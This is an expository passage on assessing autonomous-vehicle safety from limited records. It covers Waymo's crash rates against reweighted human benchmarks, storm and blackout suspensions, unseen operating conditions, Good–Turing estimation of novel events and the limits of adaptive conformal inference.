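The overall rate is 82% below the benchmark. For crashes with a serious injury or a death the difference is 95%, but that figure rests on about three crashes, where the benchmark implies 58. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant comparison. (The total has nearly reached the 275 million miles of the RAND calculation, which assumed that no deaths occurred.)

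The share of miles driven in each city has changed quickly. Phoenix accounted for 40% of the miles up to December 2025 but 23% of those added since. If each city's rate stays at the value in the table, the mix up to December gives 0.66 injury crashes per million miles, and the mix since then gives 0.70. The effect is small because the fleet's rates in the five cities differ by less than a factor of two.

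In a peer-reviewed comparison, Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's injury-crash rate was 80% below the human rate after 7.1 million miles (described in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). The reduction is about the same after 38 times as many miles and several new cities, which is the best evidence so far that a fleet can expand gradually without losing its advantage. However, a cumulative rate is slow to reflect recent changes. If the rate had been 0.60 up to December 2025 and had then risen by almost a third, to 0.79, the overall figure would be only 0.67. Waymo pools all its software releases in these figures because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each.

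Insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports, show a similar result. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to a study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of the newest cars.

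The main independent study, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found less uniform results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) estimates that, in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, the fleet had 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. That rate is 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

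San Francisco thus has the smallest reduction of the three large cities in this study but the largest, 90%, in Waymo's injury figures. The two comparisons cover different years and different kinds of crash. Police records may also explain part of the gap. California requires police to send only injury crashes to the state database, and some agencies send few or none of the others (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024, *Dynamic Benchmarks*). The missing crashes would make human drivers look better in a count of all crashes than in a count of injuries. But Los Angeles uses the same database, so its reduction should have shrunk too, unless San Francisco's records are less complete.

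The Austin result shows that the first months in a new city can provide little evidence about safety there. Waymo had only begun limited operation in Austin in 2024, so the sample was small. Over 21 million miles, its injury-crash rate there is now 84% below the benchmark.

### Reweighting the human benchmark

A taxi fleet drives more at night and in busy districts than most people do. Comparing it with the average driver in the same county would therefore make the fleet look worse than it is. Chen and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, corrected for this by applying the weighted sum to human drivers. Let $h_i$ be the human crash rate in slice $i$ of a city's driving, such as one district or one part of the day, and $w_i$ the share of the *fleet's* miles in that slice. The benchmark is then

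$$\sum_i w_i h_i ,$$

the rate that human drivers would have if they drove where and when the fleet does.

The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for San Francisco as an example. The last column is human drivers' rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed, relative to the whole-day average.

| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
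| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.87 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.52 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.87 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.85 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.52 |

With the human shares, the weighted sum is 1.00, as it should be. With Waymo's shares it is 1.15, mostly because the fleet drives 40.5% of its miles in the evening and overnight. The benchmark for airbag crashes therefore rises by about 15%. (Chen and colleagues give 16%. For serious injuries their table implies an increase of 19%, although they report 12%, so it probably contains a misprint.)

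Location makes a larger difference. Chen and colleagues divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and weighted them by Waymo's mileage. In San Francisco, this raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, a 38% increase. The rate rose by 21% in Los Angeles and 14% in Phoenix. The effect also depends on the kind of crash. The human rate for serious injuries rose by 47% in San Francisco but hardly changed in Los Angeles.

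Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later combined the two corrections in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, using hourly traffic counts. On weekends between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.67 to 6.23 times the average, depending on severity. Adjusting the benchmark to match where and when the fleet drove raised it by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Over 127 million miles, the fleet's rate of injury crashes was 82% below this adjusted benchmark.

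The correction matters more when a fleet's crash rate is close to the benchmark. If the 38% correction still applied in San Francisco, leaving it out would reduce Waymo's 90% advantage in injury crashes to 86%, which hardly affects the conclusion. But a fleet whose rate was 10% above the unadjusted benchmark would be 20% below the adjusted one, so the correction could reverse the conclusion.

The correction factor also shows that Waymo's earliest records in San Francisco and Arizona came from roads that were easier for human drivers than the ones its fleet drove later. Waymo drove its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer human crashes than the rest of the city, and the factor was below 1. It rose to 1.38 as the service spread to the busy northeast. In Arizona, the first fleet drove only in the suburb of Chandler and had a factor of 1.01.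 Its successor, which also serves central Phoenix, has a factor of 1.14.

Reweighting gives a fair benchmark for a city where the fleet already drives. Predicting the fleet's rate in the next city requires the fleet's own conditional failure rates, and human rates are a doubtful substitute. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that human drivers on surface streets have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate in Memphis as in Boston, but an automated car would not necessarily do 8.4 times worse there. The human benchmark is 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, yet Waymo's rate is higher in Los Angeles, at 0.86 against 0.67. The difference in Waymo's rates could be chance, since each is based on fewer than 60 crashes. Even so, these figures give little support to the argument that Los Angeles is "no harder" because people crash less there.

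### Crashes by light, weather and road

Other operators must report their crashes but not their miles. Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types for automated vehicles and human drivers, which requires no mileage data. The data are 2,450 reports to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, of which 828 fall in years with comparable human data. A language model sorted the written descriptions into crash types. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, with a ratio of 0.23 to 0.46. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

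Such ratios can't show whether a type of crash has become rarer. If turning crashes are 10 out of 100 crashes for human drivers and 10 out of 200 for a fleet over the same distance, their share is half as large for the fleet but their rate is the same. In this case, separate evidence comes from IIHS, which found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile for Waymo.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles and cars with driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones, matched on their circumstances. According to Jang's summary, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most scenarios, but their crashes were 5.25 times more frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times more frequent while turning.

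The figure of 5.25 is hard to interpret without mileage by light condition, which matching crashes on other circumstances doesn't supply. If automated cars drove 18% of their miles at dawn or dusk and human drivers only 4%, and neither group crashed more often per mile at those times, the odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk would still be about 5.3 times higher for the automated cars. The real shares probably did differ, though perhaps not by that much. In Chen and colleagues' data, Waymo's share of miles was twice the human share between 3 and 6 a.m. and 1.4 times the human share in the late afternoon.

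Police record whether it was raining at a crash, but Chen and colleagues found no data on how far people drive in severe weather, so they couldn't calculate a human crash rate for those conditions. Waymo says none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snow. It has also driven too few freeway miles to compare freeway driving separately.

Injury rates also depend on whether anyone is in the car. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was hurt in 14% of those crashes, compared with 44% when the car had passengers. If Waymo's cars carried passengers more often, its injury rate would therefore rise even if the cars drove exactly as before. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes are also 82% below the benchmark. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only part of Waymo's advantage.

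### Floods, freeways and snow

On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service after cars got stuck at flooded intersections next to the Panhandle park and on Bayshore Boulevard (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). At 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo stopped the entire service again ahead of forecast storms and gave no date for resuming (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

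On 20 April an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles to change their software. A month later, one of its cars stalled in Atlanta with water almost up to its headlights. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* reports that the suspension in Dallas came only three months after the February launch there.

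The Atlanta car entered the water after Waymo had issued a software update for the problem, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November, some cars instead stopped at or in the water and blocked the road. That may be a safer failure, since nobody was swept away, but a record that counts only cars driving into floods would omit it.

Waymo offered freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami until May 2026, when it suspended them to improve how its cars handle construction zones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). It later resumed them. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, and Waymo withdrew from freeways everywhere. A construction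 zone can make a freeway route unusable even if it occupies a very small part of the route.

Waymo began service in Denver in September 2026, while it was still testing its cars in snow. Starting before those tests were finished makes sense, because Waymo can gain experience on Denver's streets in autumn and keep driverless cars off them when it snows. But the 271 million miles in the other cities include almost no snow, so they can't support a forecast of failure rates in a Denver winter.

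### What a restricted record can predict

Keeping cars off the road in storms is an effective safety measure because it removes the miles with the highest failure rate. Suppose a fleet has one failure per million miles in ordinary weather and 50 per million in storms, and that storms would make up 2% of its miles if it drove through them. Its overall rate would be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50, or 1.98 failures per million miles. If the operator cancels nine-tenths of the storm miles, it avoids 45% of the failures and gives up 1.8% of the driving.

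This restricted fleet had 1.10 recorded failures per million miles. The record is accurate, but using that rate to predict all-weather service would underestimate the failure rate by almost half. The conservative bound handles this properly. Storms are about 0.2% of the recorded miles and would be 2% of the unrestricted ones, so the assessor has to multiply the old bound by $S = 9.8$, although the true failure rate rises only by a factor of 1.8.

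An operator that logs storms separately can predict failure rates better, but the storm miles it logs may not be typical. Chen and colleagues report that Waymo's cars don't operate in fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds, so the logged miles come from milder conditions. If those miles had only 25 failures per million miles, the predicted all-weather rate would be 1.48 instead of 1.98. Pausing service after the first cars get stuck distorts the log differently, because it then includes the failures from the start of the storm but no miles after that.

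Parking the fleet during storms hardly affects the comparison with human drivers, even though the human benchmark includes people who drove through them. If their crash rate doubled in storms that made up 2% of their miles, the benchmark would be only about 2% too high. So Waymo's record can support the finding that its cars crash less than people under present restrictions and still be a poor forecast of unrestricted service.

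### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, about a third of San Francisco lost electricity. Waymo's cars began stopping in the street, and the company suspended its service a little after 7 p.m. The fleet was back on the road on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

Waymo had already programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it said that they crossed 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, as reported in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But a car that was unsure could ask remote staff to confirm its choice, and so many cars asked at once that the staff couldn't keep up, according to the company's statement in Smart Cities Dive. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo finally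 told the fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves. It then changed the software to give each car information about regional outages.

The failure rate at a dark signal therefore depended on how many other cars were at dark signals. Suppose, as an invented example, that remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute. If 20 cars each send one request a minute, nobody waits. If 200 cars do, 150 requests a minute go unanswered, and more cars block the road. A failure rate estimated from thousands of dark signals, each encountered in a small local outage, would have been accurate for small outages but badly wrong for this Saturday. A larger fleet makes the problem worse unless the operator adds staff or reduces the number of requests.

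Blackouts also undermine the assumption that blockages on different miles are independent. Suppose that a fleet blocks a road five times per million miles in ordinary traffic, and that once every 20 million miles, on average, a blackout stops another 100 cars, each of which blocks a road. The true average is then 10 blockages per million miles. A record of 20 million miles has a 37% chance of containing no blackout, and would then show about 100 blockages, or 5 per million miles. An assessor who treated these as independent would report a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 6 per million miles, which excludes the true rate of 10. For estimating that rate, 20 million miles provide only as much information as about 400,000 independent miles.

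Adding cars to a fleet doesn't provide more evidence about how often a city has blackouts. If a fleet has operated in one city for 300 days without a blackout, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a blackout is about 1% per day. Ten times as many cars would drive ten times as many miles in those 300 days, and the usual bound per mile would fall to a tenth. The bound per day would stay the same, because the power grid would still have been observed for only 300 days. Each blackout would also affect ten times as many cars. For failures caused by events that affect many cars at once, the assessor should count days, storms or outages instead of miles.

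Running a fleet in several cities provides more days of data that are nearly independent, but storms in May 2026 led Waymo to suspend service in six cities within about a week. Cars of the same make also share software and remote support, so their failures can be related. In April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's automated taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in one Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

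Waymo's crash comparison counts these stoppages only if another vehicle hits the stopped car. That is reasonable for a measure of injuries, but a city's fire department would also want to know how often stopped cars block roads, which can't be calculated from the injury record.

### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

Something similar happened in hospitals in the spring of 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients and alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19.

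| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the increase arose because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 9% to 14% with the same number of alerts. But the number of alerts rose by 43%, so the hospitals must have had more patients whose condition triggered them, many presumably with a disease that didn't exist when the program's makers developed it.

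Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were right. The program may have correctly flagged more dangerously ill patients, or it may have misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis. The number of alerts alone can't show which happened, just as a rise in hard braking can't show whether driving has become more dangerous. Even accurate alerts could overwhelm nurses already short of time. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

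The parallel with the vehicles is fairly close. One event reached many hospitals within weeks, so the records from the 24 hospitals were not independent tests, although the change varied more among the smaller hospitals. The response was also to suspend the system first and investigate afterwards. But a hospital can keep calculating scores while it withholds the alerts, and later compare those scores with what happened to the patients, whereas a parked taxi collects no data on how it would have handled the flood.

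### What operators have to report

In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. A 2025 amendment exempted many trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, but companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. California has separately required companies that test on public roads to report crashes since 2014, including those with property damage of any amount.

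Neither rule requires companies to report how many miles they drive, or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes serious enough for a police report, but without mileage it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company. It concluded that the present system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. The crash reports are also inconsistent. Jang found that Waymo marks a driverless car as having no operator, while Cruise listed a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes with no operator therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

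The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences in service. The draft UN rules described earlier required both reporting and monitoring.

For predicting failures in a changing environment, the most useful addition to the US rules would be mileage by operating condition. The crash databases that Popov searched lacked it, but Waymo's voluntary downloads now nearly provide it for location, listing the company's miles in each small cell of the map and where its crashes occurred. A regulator could ask all operators for the same data, with miles also divided by weather, light and road type, and for a log of the hours when they suspended service.

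## Conditions that have never been observed

The lack of snow in Waymo's record is one case of a limitation that affects every method described so far. It follows from three premises:

1. A record constrains failure rates only in conditions that occurred in it.
2. Future operation may include other conditions.
3. Unless some assumption links a new condition to familiar ones, its failure rate can be anything from 0 to 1.

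If new conditions make up a share $u$ of future miles, they could add as much as $u$ to the overall failure rate, however long the record is.

Bishop and Povyakalo's worst-case calculation gives the same answer. A class with no tests uses none of the budget, so the worst case sets its failure rate to 1 and adds its whole share to the bound.

### How strong the premises are

The first premise follows from arithmetic. Suppose two cars drive identically on dry and wet roads, but in snow one drives well and the other crashes on every mile. In a city without snow, both cars have the same chance of producing any given driving record, so no record from that city can be evidence of which car produced it.

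A condition counts as new here only if it differs from past conditions in a way that affects how often the system fails. No two miles have the same traffic, light and pedestrians, so if any difference were enough, no record would support any prediction. Engineers don't always know which differences affect the failure rate.

The second premise is weakest where the operator controls the environment. The operator of the mining trucks described earlier, for example, can list most of the conditions the trucks will meet. Popov considers it difficult to foresee all operating conditions on public roads. Even a well-defined operational design domain can contain conditions with hardly any data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The car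 may never have learned to recognise the sign, even though it is inside the domain.

The third premise is compatible with trusting a new bridge, even though nobody has observed it in every possible wind. Engineers have a well-tested theory of how steel responds to loads, and the premise allows them to use it to link the winds they have measured to the ones they haven't. It is difficult to find a link for automated vehicles that deserves similar trust.

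Similarity to familiar conditions is one possible basis for predicting the failure rate in a new one. A car that copes with heavy rain will probably cope with sleet, because both reduce visibility and grip. The fleet's history can provide some support for this approach. Suppose a fleet has entered ten new conditions, and its failure rate in each was at most five times the rate in the most similar familiar condition. If the next new condition is like a random draw from the same source, the chance that its ratio of new to familiar failure rate is higher than all ten earlier ratios is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and there is no limit on how much higher it could be.

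Physical limits can give firmer bounds, though usually on the severity of failures. A shuttle limited to 10 miles per hour has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 40, whatever the weather. This supports a low limit on deaths per collision in conditions nobody has tested, but not on the number of collisions.

### Recognising a new condition and stopping

The car could also detect that it has left familiar conditions and come to a safe stop. Popov says that leaving the operational design domain should trigger such a stop, but notes that both the detection and the stop can fail. He also points out that an accident outside the domain doesn't count against a safety claim that covers only the domain. A manufacturer's claim can therefore remain true even if its cars injure people after failing to detect that they have left the domain.

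To include those injuries, let $m$ be the probability that the car misses a new condition and $s$ the probability that an attempted stop ends in a failure. If the car could fail on every mile where it misses the change, new conditions add at most

$$u\,\bigl(m+(1-m)s\bigr)$$

to the failure rate. With $u$ at one in 10,000, $m$ at 1% and $s$ at 0.1%, this is about 1.1 per million miles instead of 100 per million.

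The value of $m$ is hard to justify because it is a failure rate in conditions that nobody has observed. Developers can estimate it by keeping some familiar conditions, such as snow, out of the detector's training data and checking whether it flags them. But 300 correctly flagged pictures of one snowstorm are evidence about only one kind of novelty. To apply this estimate to unknown conditions, developers must assume that those conditions are about as easy to recognise as the ones they left out.

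How a detector works also affects what it can miss. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of monitor for an aircraft system that finds the runway in camera images. A monitor can check specified limits on position, speed or weather, compare each image with the training data, or look for signs that the model is making a mistake. The limits are the easiest to test, but they cover only what somebody thought to specify, and a model can fail well within them. An image's unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, since a model may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones.

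A very sensitive detector creates its own risks. If it wrongly stops the car once in every 1,000 ordinary miles, and $s$ is 0.1% for those stops too, they add one failure per million miles, about as many as the undetected new conditions add in the example above. In situations that affect a whole city, such as the San Francisco blackout, $s$ may also be higher.

A level 5 vehicle has an unlimited domain and can never leave it, so it would have to recognise unfamiliar conditions inside it.

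### Estimating how often something new turns up

The second premise says that new conditions may occur, without saying how often. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Sort $n$ trips into types and let $f_1$ be the number of types that occurred on exactly one trip. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trip is of a new type is

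$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reason is that exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ trips have a type that occurs on no other trip in the record, so a fraction $f_1/n$ of the trips would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest.

The algebra agrees. A type with probability $p$ occurs exactly once in $n$ independent trips with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all types and dividing by $n$ gives an expected value for the estimate of

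$$\sum p\,(1-p)^{n-1},$$

which is also the expected probability of meeting a new type after $n-1$ trips. The extra trip hardly matters when $n$ is large.

With 40 such types in a million trips, the estimated chance of meeting a new type on the next trip is 4 in 100,000. If a trip averages five miles, the RAND figures for human drivers correspond to about 0.4 reported injuries per 100,000 trips and one death per 18 million trips. The chance of meeting a new type is therefore ten times the injury rate and more than 700 times the death rate. Even if nothing about the city changes, this record alone can't show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. That would also require an argument that the cars get safely through nearly all their first encounters with a new type.

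*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) found that the estimator's mean squared error is at most about $0.62/n$ for any distribution of types. For a million trips, this allows a typical error of 80 in 100,000, twenty times the estimate. The error is much smaller when rare types are few, with a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are 20 such types, the standard deviation is about 0.9 in 100,000, so the estimate of 4 in 100,000 would be fairly good.

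The estimate covers the total probability of all unseen events. It doesn't give the probability of each one, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out, so an operator can't use it to find the chance of, say, a volcanic ash cloud.

The result also depends on how finely the operator sorts the trips. If the only types are "dry", "rain" and "snow", soon none will have occurred exactly once, and the estimate will be zero. But most trips may be unique if the operator records every combination of weather, road, traffic and lighting. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, then into 44 and 78 types by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The share of recordings in thinly covered types rose each time. With even finer types, about 95% of the probability was in types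 with fewer than five examples.

Pal and colleagues report almost the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, which isn't surprising with so few patients and so many possible diagnoses. They also calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which give types that never occurred a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how sparse the data are for types that did occur, and it is little guide to new ones. An operator who wants a meaningful Good–Turing estimate should choose types that plausibly differ in failure rate, and choose them before looking at the results.

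### Why the estimate doesn't carry over to a new city

Good–Turing estimation assumes that past and future trips are independent draws from the same distribution. If the million trips with 40 unique types all took place in a warm city, the estimate of 4 in 100,000 is a reasonable forecast for that city. If the operator then moves the fleet to a place where 15% of trips are in snow, the true chance of a new condition is at least 15%, but the estimate is still 4 in 100,000.

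The assumption can also fail without a move. A citywide event such as a blackout may affect 1,000 trips in one evening. Its type then occurs 1,000 times in the log, so it adds nothing to $f_1$, even though it had never been seen before that day. Counting days instead of trips again solves the problem. If three types of event each occurred on only one day out of 1,000, the estimated chance that a new type will appear tomorrow is 0.3%. The operator would then expect about one new type a year, even if every type in the log occurred on more than one trip.

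### Adjusting after every error

Adaptive conformal inference seems to avoid the problem because its guarantee requires no assumption about how the environment changes. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) starts from conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted answer with a set large enough to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. For example, a car might predict the region where a pedestrian will be in one second, then check a second later whether the pedestrian is inside it.

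Let $\alpha$ be the target error rate, such as 10%. At each step the method uses a working rate $\alpha_t$, and it makes the region just large enough that a fraction $\alpha_t$ of recent outcomes would have fallen outside. Then it sets

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With the step size $\gamma=0.005$ that Gibbs and Candès used, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and so enlarges the next region. A correct prediction raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005. The changes balance when one prediction in ten is wrong.

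After $T$ steps, the average error rate satisfies

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The proof relies on $\alpha_t$ staying between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the region includes every possible answer, so the next prediction can't be wrong and $\alpha_t$ rises. If it exceeds 1, the region is empty, so the next prediction must be wrong and $\alpha_t$ falls. The total change in $\alpha_t$ is $\gamma$ times the sum of the differences $\alpha-\text{err}_t$, so this sum is bounded too. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$, the average error rate is within 0.018 of the target after 10,000 steps, whatever happens to the data.

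Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move each day, aiming for 90% of the forecasts to be correct. They examined 12 stocks and showed the four for which a fixed working rate clearly failed. One was the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose share price moved far outside the fixed method's predictions during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% over two-year periods for those four stocks and did well on the other eight.

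This doesn't refute the argument about unseen conditions, because the proof relies on a prediction too broad to be wrong. A predicted region that covers the whole street contains the pedestrian in any weather. A car that acts on this prediction has to stop, so the guarantee ensures safety only if stopping is safe, which is the same linking assumption as before.

The guarantee also concerns an average over time, so it does not limit the risk of the next trip. A method could meet a 10% error target while getting every prediction in snow wrong, if snow made up 5% of predictions and 5.3% of the rest were wrong. Adaptive conformal inference would react to a long snowfall, but with the numbers above it could make 23 errors in a row before its prediction region grew to include everything.

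### What later versions add

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) showed in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that strict control of the average error rate can make individual predictions worse. Even with perfectly calibrated regions, the number of errors in a million predictions would vary by about 300 around the expected 100,000. The rule above can keep the number within 181 of the target only by deliberately making some regions too large or too small, and these fluctuations continue even if the environment never changes. Gui and colleagues proved that this harm disappears if the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$. Their method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the average is about to break the limit. They still need assumptions about the data to control the error probability at each step.

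Other successors deal with outcomes that arrive late. If each outcome arrives $\tau$ steps after the prediction, El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, split the process into $\tau$ interleaved sequences that each follow the original rule. The possible deviation then grows in proportion to $\tau$. Their simulations ran for 7,000 steps with delays of up to 40. At a step size of 0.004, one of those they tried, the limit on the deviation for the longest delay is 1.3, which excludes nothing. They also derived a bound on typical errors at a single step, but it assumes that the environment moves between states in a statistically stable way, which is not true of a permanent move to a new city.

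*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method meant to restore the target rate sooner after a change, but the method can respond only once the change has occurred. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers operators who can't track every prediction until its outcome is known, and so lose some outcomes.

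*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where nobody ever learns whether the system's own predictions were right. At each step, the system either makes a prediction or asks for the correct answer, for example from a human expert. Over a million steps, it asks about 10,000 times, and the share of correct predictions falls short of the target by on the order of 1%. The shortfall and the share of steps on which the system asks both shrink as $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so a shortfall on the order of one in a million would take about $10^{18}$ steps.

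For rare failures, even prompt and complete feedback isn't enough. Suppose that each step is a mile, an error is a crash that injures someone, and the target is one in a million. With $\gamma=0.005$, the limit on the deviation falls to one in a million only after about 200 million miles. A crash near the start would push $\alpha_t$ below zero, and because $\alpha_t$ rises by only $5\times10^{-9}$ per mile, it would take a million miles to recover. Throughout that distance, the car would have to drive in a way that can't cause an injury, which is impossible.

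The method is better suited to frequent errors that the system can observe immediately. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies it to a robot's predictions of what will happen next, and has the safety check cover a wider range of outcomes when those predictions have been poor. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines it with a learned filter that overrides unsafe actions. A car could use it to widen its safety margins when braking distances in snow turn out longer than predicted.

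### A fleet moves to a snowier city

An example shows how monitoring and conservative bounds differ. A fleet has driven 10 million miles without a crash that injured anyone: 9 million on dry roads, 950,000 in rain and 50,000 in snow. In the next city, 70% of its miles will be on dry roads, 15% in rain and 15% in snow.

Pooling all the miles gives a 95% bound of 3/10,000,000, or $3\times10^{-7}$ injury crashes per mile. Snow's share will grow from 0.5% to 15%, so the scale factor $S$ is 30 and the reweighted bound is $9\times10^{-6}$.

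Suppose the fleet then drives a million miles in the new city, 150,000 of them in snow, without an injury crash. It now has 200,000 snowy miles without an injury crash, and the reweighted bound falls to 0.15 × 3/200,000, or about $2.2\times10^{-6}$. An operator with no earlier record would have a bound of $3\times10^{-6}$ after the same million miles, so the fleet's first 10 million miles lower the bound by only a quarter.

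Suppose the fleet has never driven on ice, and freezing rain covers the roads with it for about nine hours once every ten years. If the cars drive day and night, that is $10^{-4}$ of their driving. Ice could then raise the long-run failure rate by as much as $10^{-4}$, which is 45 times the bound for all the other conditions together. If the icy hours were spread evenly over time, the million miles in the new city would have included about 100 miles on ice. Because they come in a single storm, the fleet will probably not encounter ice in the first year.

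| Stage | Pooled 95% bound | Reweighted bound | What monitoring reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $9\times10^{-6}$ | No injury crashes; 0.5% of miles in snow |
| After a million clean miles in the new city | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ | $2.2\times10^{-6}$ | No injury crashes; 15% snow in recent miles, 1.8% in the whole record |
| Allowing for freezing rain | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | No change until the first storm |

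The last reweighted bound is very pessimistic because it assumes a crash on every icy mile, but it is easy to improve. If 150 miles on an icy test track produced no crash, the 95% bound for freezing rain would be 2% per mile, and its contribution would fall to $2\times10^{-6}$. The assessor should allow for the extra 5% chance of error, and the track has to resemble real streets. Rare conditions need little testing once somebody has thought of them. But the operator can't test for a condition that nobody has thought of, and the share of such conditions is also unknown.

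### What a wrong answer would cost

Suppose the operator relies on the pooled bound and removes its safety drivers on the first day. If the true rate in the new city is $9\times10^{-6}$, the fleet will have an injury crash every 110,000 miles on average. Two crashes within 220,000 miles would have only a 0.2% chance at the pooled rate, so an alert operator would probably suspend the service after the second, and the mistake would lead to about two injury crashes.

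A smaller error could go undetected for much longer. If the true rate is $10^{-6}$ per mile, more than three times the pooled bound, the fleet has a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without an injury crash. A single crash in that distance would be only weak evidence of a higher rate, because the chance of at least one is 26% even at the pooled rate.

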